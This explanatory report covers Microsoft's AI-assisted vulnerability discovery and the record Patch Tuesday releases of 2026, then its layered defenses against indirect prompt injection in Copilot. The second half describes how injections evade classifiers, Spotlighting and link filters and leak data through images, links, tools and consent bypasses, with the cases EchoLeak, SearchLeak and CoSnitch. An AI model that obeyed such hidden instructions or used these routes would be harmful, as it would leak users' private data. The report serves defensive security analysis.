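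In a second test, Microsoft ran MDASH on old versions of two Windows components to see whether it would find flaws that MSRC had since confirmed. It found 96% of 28 flaws in one component and all seven in the other. Microsoft warned that these results do not predict how many future flaws the system will find. The results also call for caution because Microsoft designed the agents by studying past flaws and their fixes, and did not say whether those included the flaws in the test. Nor did it report the number of false alarms, so the results do not show how much work the system would create for the engineers who check its findings.

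MDASH scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a public benchmark of 1,507 real flaws. The next-best system scored about five points lower. But each task comes with a description of the flaw, so CyberGym mainly tests whether a system can reproduce a known problem.

The results on Linux are more convincing because people outside Microsoft decided what to accept. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers used MDASH to investigate the kernel, the core of the operating system. They sent its developers 59 reports, which led to 33 CVEs and 38 accepted fixes. The researchers also built eight working demonstrations in which an ordinary user took full control of the machine.

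### The growth of Patch Tuesday

Microsoft's prediction of larger releases was correct. These are the numbers of flaws fixed in 2026:

- March: 83, according to CyberScoop.
- April and May: 164 and 130, according to CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026).
- June: 219, according to Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026).
- July: 622, according to the security company NSFOCUS.
- September: 974, according to Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft discloses two actively exploited zero-days among 974 vulnerabilities*.
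- October: 1,411, according to Muncaster (2026), in *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs*, or 1,413, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*.
- November: about 1,090, according to Childs, or 1,235, according to Nair (2026), in *Microsoft Fixes 1235 Security Vulnerabilities And 1 Zero-Day Vulnerability In November 2026*.

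The next release is due on December 8.

Counts differ partly because people include different things. Microsoft's release note for September, which *September 2026 Security Updates* (2026) reproduces, lists 974 Microsoft flaws and another 25 in other companies' software. Adding up the note's figures for each product gives 1,085, because this counts 111 Office flaws twice, under both Office and Office 2016. Some analysts also leave out cloud flaws that customers cannot patch. DShield's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday October 2025* (2025) excluded those and third-party flaws, and counted 157 for that month.

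The growth is far too large for counting methods to explain. Muncaster notes that Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in all of 2025, and attributes the surge to the company's use of AI. Childs's claim that October and November each exceeded every previous full year is doubtful for November. Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, cites the security company Tenable's figure of 1,261 for 2020, which is higher than either count for November.

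Known attacks have not grown with the number of fixes. By October, Microsoft had fixed more than 4,000 flaws in 2026, but the US government had added only 26 Microsoft flaws that year to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used. When Microsoft released its monthly fixes, attackers were already exploiting two of September's flaws, one of October's and one of November's.

### Deciding what to patch first

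In October 2026 Microsoft proposed "risk cohorts" to help customers decide what to patch first, as iTnews' *Microsoft floats "risk cohorts" as patch load hits record size* reported. The cohorts appear to group flaws by the part of the system they affect. In November Childs listed the affected areas, such as Windows networking and remote access, and wondered how closely the list would match Microsoft's cohorts.

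Grouping makes a list of a thousand flaws easier to divide among the people responsible for different systems, but it can also mislead them. One of November's most serious flaws was in Windows Search, but attackers could reach it through Exchange, Microsoft's mail server, by emailing a malicious attachment. The server triggered the flaw when it indexed the attachment, before anyone opened the message. A mail team that looked only at the Exchange group could miss the flaw.

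Severity is not a safe guide either. The one November flaw that attackers were already using, in Outlook, was rated only Moderate. It could expose a form of the user's password that lets an attacker log in as them. A company that started with the Critical flaws would have left it until late. The Outlook case supports Microsoft's advice to customers in May to consider their exposure and any signs of exploitation as well as the severity score.

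Customers also depend on the quality of Microsoft's notices. The November notice for a Critical flaw in Azure OpenAI, the company's cloud service for OpenAI's models, said that customers had to act, but Childs found no instructions telling them what to do.

### What researchers must now document

Microsoft's other change in October concerned incoming reports. Since October 20, Microsoft (2026) has rated each one Complete or Not Complete, replacing the older levels of report quality. To be Complete, a report needs:

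- clear steps to reproduce the flaw and a reliable proof of concept, reduced to what is necessary;
- the type of flaw and a technical analysis, with the root cause as far as the researcher can determine it;
- the affected platform, version and, where relevant, component;
- what an attacker needs before starting, and what the attack achieves;
- any further evidence that Microsoft requires for that type of flaw.

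One missing item makes the report Not Complete. Such a report can still earn an award, but a Complete one may earn more. Microsoft assesses severity separately, so good documentation does not raise a flaw's severity.

The change makes sense. Engineers can fix a flaw sooner if they can reproduce it without writing back to the researcher, and the time saved grows with the number of reports. A working proof of concept also helps them distinguish real flaws from reports that only sound plausible, which AI can produce in large numbers.

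But the rules suit ordinary software better than AI products. A language model can respond differently to the same input, and an injection that works three times in ten may still be dangerous. Microsoft's summary of the requirements does not specify how often an attack must work to count as "reliable". An outsider also cannot inspect Copilot's model or most of the software around it, so the root cause may be a guess. The words "to the extent possible" allow for this, but MSRC decides what was possible.

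The rating also makes it harder to decide when to report a flaw. Microsoft judges completeness on the first submission, and the award normally goes to the first person to submit an eligible report. As AI leads more people to the same flaws, a researcher who spends another week on the analysis risks losing the whole award to someone else, but reporting at once may mean less money for an incomplete report.

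### Whether the surge favors defenders

Gallagher argued in April that AI-led discovery can help defenders even as attackers adopt the same tools, because every flaw Microsoft fixes is one fewer for attackers to use. While a flaw is still secret, Microsoft also has the advantage that its AI can read the private source code of Windows, which attackers' AI generally cannot. Childs thinks AI is worse at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software than at working backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs.

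That second ability weakens the argument once a fix is public. Each patch gives attackers a clue to a flaw that remains open on every machine without the update. A larger release gives them more clues, and the outcome then depends on how quickly customers install it. Childs also cautions that a drop in attacks on unpatched flaws does not mean fewer attacks overall. The count of 26 known exploited flaws is encouraging, but the government adds a flaw to its catalog only after someone has noticed an attack.

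The argument is stronger for Copilot, because Microsoft can repair its own servers before it announces anything. Windows customers have to install the fixes themselves. Krebs reports that companies often test updates before installing them widely, in case a fix breaks other software, and that the large releases are straining their security teams. Muncaster cites a survey by the security firm Socura in which 22% of British security chiefs said they had called in sick or booked time off to avoid Patch Tuesday. Without a figure from before the surge, it is hard to say how much of this avoidance is new.

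Microsoft's September release fixed 723 flaws in Windows, but the fixes were cumulative, so administrators needed to install only one update for each version of Windows. However, they could not install the most urgent fixes and postpone the rest. In practice, they can choose only which computers to update first. A company that can test and install one large update quickly will gain the most from Microsoft's discoveries.

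## How Microsoft defends against prompt injection, and what Copilot flaws show

In July 2025 Microsoft described on the MSRC blog how it defends its AI products against indirect prompt injection. Some of the defenses prevent an injection, some detect it, and some limit the harm if it succeeds. Microsoft also distinguishes probabilistic defenses, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model outputs.

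Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses, such as a rule that stops a chat window from loading images from unknown websites, because they work even if an attacker controls every word the model writes. But it cannot always use them. Its filters, such as those that look for suspicious emails, remain probabilistic because reliable detection is still an unsolved problem.

The earlier example of a supplier's email with a hidden instruction shows how the defenses work together. Suppose the instruction is to send a confidential contract to an outside address, and an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarize the email.

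### Preventing the injection

The first defense is the system prompt, where developers can tell the model to ignore any instructions it finds in documents. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) found in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that such a warning by itself had almost no effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023.

Spotlighting, the technique these Microsoft researchers developed, changes the outside text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. It has three modes, shown here on the sentence "Lunch is at noon."

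- Delimiting puts markers around the text: `<<Lunch is at noon.>>`
- Datamarking puts a marker between the words: `Lunch^is^at^noon.`
- Encoding rewrites the text in a code that the model can read, such as base64: `THVuY2ggaXMgYXQgbm9vbi4=`

In each mode the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues tested the modes on 1,000 artificial documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. Without Spotlighting, GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction in roughly 50% to 60% of cases when summarizing. Delimiting cut this rate by about half, datamarking reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about a document, the rate was 8% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

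Datamarking did not measurably reduce the model's performance on four language benchmarks. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo much worse at its tasks because the model often decoded the text incorrectly, but the stronger GPT-4 mostly handled the encoded text.

The test attacks were simple, and the researchers explained how a better-informed attacker could get around each mode. Someone who knows the delimiters can include them in the hostile text. An attack written without spaces escapes simple datamarking, so the researchers recommended random markers in random places. They also warned against ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. Applying it twice restores the original, so an attacker can write the instruction in ROT13 and the defense will turn it back into plain English. Microsoft's 2025 post nevertheless gives ROT13 as an example of a suitable code.

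Hines and colleagues did not know why Spotlighting works. Google's Gemini team offered an explanation in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). In its experiments, Spotlighting worked mainly by breaking up the words that trigger the model, and the team expected it to be weak against attacks in some languages. If this explanation is right, the model has not learned to separate data from instructions, and an attacker may succeed with wording that the markers don't break up.

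Spotlighting makes Copilot less likely to follow the instruction hidden in the supplier's email. If Copilot follows it anyway, a later defense has to stop the attack.

### Detecting the injection

Prompt Shields is a classifier, a model that sorts text into attacks and harmless content. Microsoft trained it on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating it. When it flags an email, the application has to block the text or take some other protective action. Security staff can also see the alert.

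The classifier's task is difficult because an attack can look ordinary. As Zarfati pointed out when introducing the product, a request to forward important emails is harmless if the user types it but dangerous if it comes from a stranger. Prompt Shields would probably catch the supplier's hidden text if it copied a well-known attack, but might miss a polite request that read like ordinary office mail.

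Microsoft tested this in a public contest called LLMail-Inject. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message to a specified address. At the hardest level, the message also had to include a profit forecast from another email. Participants knew which defenses they faced and received feedback on every attempt.

In the MSRC post, Microsoft counted more than 800 participants and over 370,000 prompts. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) gives final figures of 839 participants and 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were unique. Microsoft's prompt count matches the number of submissions in the first of two phases, so it includes many repeats.

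Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions succeeded. That sounds reassuring, but a team could keep trying. These are the shares of teams that eventually succeeded at the hardest level against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini:

| Defense | Teams that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60% |
| Spotlighting | 53% |
| TaskTracker, which looks for signs of an injection in a model's internal activity | 44% |
| A second language model acting as judge | 32% |
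| All of these together | 17% |

Prompt Shields also did worst when the researchers later ran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool. Its newer version caught 68% of them, while the language model judge caught 99.4%. The researchers had set the detectors to raise no false alarms on a set of harmless emails, and a looser setting would presumably have caught more attacks. A judge also costs much more to run, which matters for a product that reads millions of emails.

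For the second phase, Microsoft strengthened several defenses at once, and nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues could not tell which change was responsible. Probabilistic defenses generally make attacks harder, but attackers who can adapt and keep trying often get through.

### Limiting the harm

Microsoft therefore assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to stop them from doing damage. It compares this approach to the protections in ordinary software that keep attackers from exploiting memory errors.

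The first defense is access control. A company can label the contract so that Copilot may not summarize it. The hidden instruction cannot reach the text, however well it is written. But the employee also loses Copilot's help with that file, and somebody has to label it correctly.

If Copilot can read the contract, the attacker still needs a way to get the contents out. Microsoft lists four:

- Images. The model's answer includes an image whose web address contains the stolen text. The browser contacts the attacker's server to load the image, so the data leaves without a click.
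- Links. The stolen text is in the address of a link, and leaves when the user clicks it.
- Tools. The assistant sends or publishes the data directly, for example in a public code repository.
- Covert channels. The attacker learns one bit of information from whether the assistant uses a tool whose effects are visible from outside.

Microsoft deterministically blocks some of these routes, including certain images and untrusted links. If the supplier's instruction relies on a blocked route, it fails even though it has taken over the model. Each route needs its own rule, because blocking images doesn't stop a tool from sending mail.

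When blocking is impractical, Microsoft asks for the user's consent. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it. This would stop the contract from leaving by email if the employee read the draft and noticed something wrong. But people who see many requests may start to approve them without reading them.

None of these measures stops the hidden text from distorting the summary, for example by making Copilot leave out a price increase. Only prevention and detection can help with that, and both are probabilistic.

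### Tracking where data came from

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a deterministic defense developed by Microsoft researchers that covers more than one route. FIDES labels every piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. It then uses those labels to decide what an AI agent may do, rather than trying to recognize hostile text.

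The labels follow the data as the agent combines it. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. Only people who may read both documents may read a summary of them. If R(x) and R(y) are the sets of people who may read documents x and y, the summary's permitted readers are R(x) ∩ R(y).

FIDES can apply two rules before the agent uses a tool. The first is that untrusted data must not have influenced the decision to take a consequential action, such as making a payment. The second is that if the tool sends information, every recipient must be allowed to read it.

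On their own, these rules would make an assistant nearly useless once it had read an outside email. FIDES avoids this by keeping the email away from the model that plans the work, which receives only a placeholder. A second model, which has no tools, summarizes the email, and the software stores the summary behind another placeholder. The agent can then send the summary to a colleague the user has named. The supplier's hidden text may corrupt the summary, but it cannot make the planning model look for the contract or change the recipient.

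For some tasks, the planning model needs information from the email, such as whether it contains a meeting request. The second model can be limited to a yes-or-no answer, which cannot contain an instruction.

When both rules are enforced, FIDES guarantees that confidential data does not flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. The guarantee does not cover what an observer could infer from timing or from the order in which the agent uses its tools. It also depends on the labels being correct and the user's request being trustworthy.

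Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. With GPT-4o, 152 injections succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES. The benchmark had recorded three against FIDES, but the researchers inspected them and concluded that they were not real successes. They had labeled as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, whereas a company would have to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from.

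The cost in usefulness was high. These are the shares of tasks each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Tasks | Unprotected agent | Ordinary agent with the rules | FIDES with the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than an ordinary agent under the same rules. But it completed 50% of tasks on average, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, raised the FIDES score for travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble using placeholders.

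Even a better model would not complete every task under FIDES. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as paying a bill. FIDES blocks the payment because it is designed to stop the agent from acting on instructions in untrusted files.

In the 2025 post, Microsoft presented FIDES as research toward its next generation of defenses, not as part of Copilot. Microsoft has since added information-flow control to its advice for developers in *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*. It also recommends giving agents only minimal, short-lived privileges and watching for departures from the planned task, but warns that extra layers of defense can cause delays and block legitimate work.

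### Four leaks from Bing Chat and Copilot

On April 8, 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported to MSRC that Bing Chat could leak data through images. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat* explains that a comment or advertisement on a web page could take over the chat and make it send the attacker other text from the page and the conversation. The layer that limits harm failed because Bing Chat displayed images from any website. Microsoft told Rehberger on June 15 that it had fixed the problem. From the outside, the fix appeared to include a rule that let the chat load images only from a few trusted addresses, several of them Bing's own. Rehberger disclosed the flaw on his blog and said the severity score of such flaws is High. In its 2025 post, Microsoft credited him with reporting an image leak of this kind.

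EchoLeak, or CVE-2025-32711, was more serious because the victim did not have to do anything unusual. Aim Labs, a security research group, found that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak whatever data it was working with. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the group contacted Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its fix in May. Reddy and Gujral found in *EchoLeak* that the attack first evaded Microsoft's injection classifier, then got around its removal of links, which was meant to block one way for data to get out.

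Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, while its score in the US National Vulnerability Database was 7.5, according to the CVE record reproduced by GCVE (2025). Microsoft published the CVE entry on June 11, the day Aim Labs released its report. The MSRC post on defenses the following month did not mention EchoLeak, although the case would have been a good test of those defenses.

The June 2026 flaw SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) again used an image. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes how one click on a link could expose a victim's emails, meeting details, company files and login codes. The link carried a request that Copilot ran as if the user had typed it. The Next Web noted that filters for suspicious links were unlikely to catch it because it led to a genuine Microsoft address.

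Two deterministic protections then failed. SC Media reported that the browser could act on an image in Copilot's answer while the answer was still arriving, and that the attacker got around the restriction on image addresses by routing the request through Bing. Microsoft disclosed the flaw on June 4 in a CVE entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The entry gives the flaw a score of only 6.5 despite its Critical rating, and does not explain the fix.

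CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) is the chain of flaws in consumer Copilot that could also plant instructions in the assistant's permanent memory. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a link that ran an attacker's request as soon as the page opened. An undocumented setting removed the need to press Enter, so the consent layer failed. Varonis' researchers learned about the setting by asking Copilot why such an attack was impossible. The request could collect the victim's mail and other data, then send it out through Copilot's feature for reading web pages. A browser rule about images would not have stopped this, because Copilot itself contacted the attacker's server.

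Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on August 18, 2026. In its advisory that day, Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, with a score of 8.8, and credited three people: one at Varonis, one at Microsoft and one with no listed company. As with SearchLeak, Microsoft disclosed the flaw through a CVE entry and left the technical explanation to Varonis.

No one could have worked out which layers failed using the CVE entries alone. Microsoft gave EchoLeak, SearchLeak and a third flaw, CVE-2026-26129, the same title, "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability".

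### Whether the flaws refute the layered approach

Microsoft expects some injections to get past prevention and detection, so a successful injection isn't evidence against its approach. But it also wrote that it designs its systems so that a successful injection "will not lead to security impacts for customers". SearchLeak and CoSnitch, both disclosed after the post, show that Microsoft had not achieved this, because each could have exposed private data. Microsoft and Varonis knew of no attacks that used either flaw.

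Attacks that Prompt Shields stopped don't get CVEs, so a list of disclosed flaws contains only failures and doesn't show that layered defenses are useless. LLMail-Inject is better evidence, because it found the combined defenses much harder to beat than any one of them.

The strongest criticism concerns the deterministic layer. Microsoft wrote that it responds to a report by protecting against the whole class of flaws, including variants. Yet three years after Rehberger's report, SearchLeak sent data out through an image. It did so using Bing, whose addresses the 2023 rule had trusted. The two products may not have shared that rule, but the weakness is similar. A guarantee that the browser will load images only from trusted addresses gives little protection if a trusted address will fetch something from an attacker.

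Commenting on EchoLeak, the software developer Willison (2025) argued that the same kind of flaw will keep appearing wherever a system combines private data, text from strangers and a way to send data out. On this view, Microsoft can block individual routes for sending data out, but the danger remains until it removes one of the three elements entirely. Copilot needs private data and outside text to do its job, so Microsoft would have to close every route out.

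FIDES offers a way to control them because it checks who will receive the data, whatever tool the agent uses. It would need changes to stop these four attacks. Costa and colleagues checked only the agent's use of tools, and the image leaks happened in its replies to the user. They note that the same checks could cover replies. In SearchLeak and CoSnitch, the attacker's words also arrived as the user's own request, which FIDES treats as trusted. Its recipient check could still have stopped CoSnitch from sending a victim's mail to a stranger's server if Microsoft had treated opening a web page as sending data.
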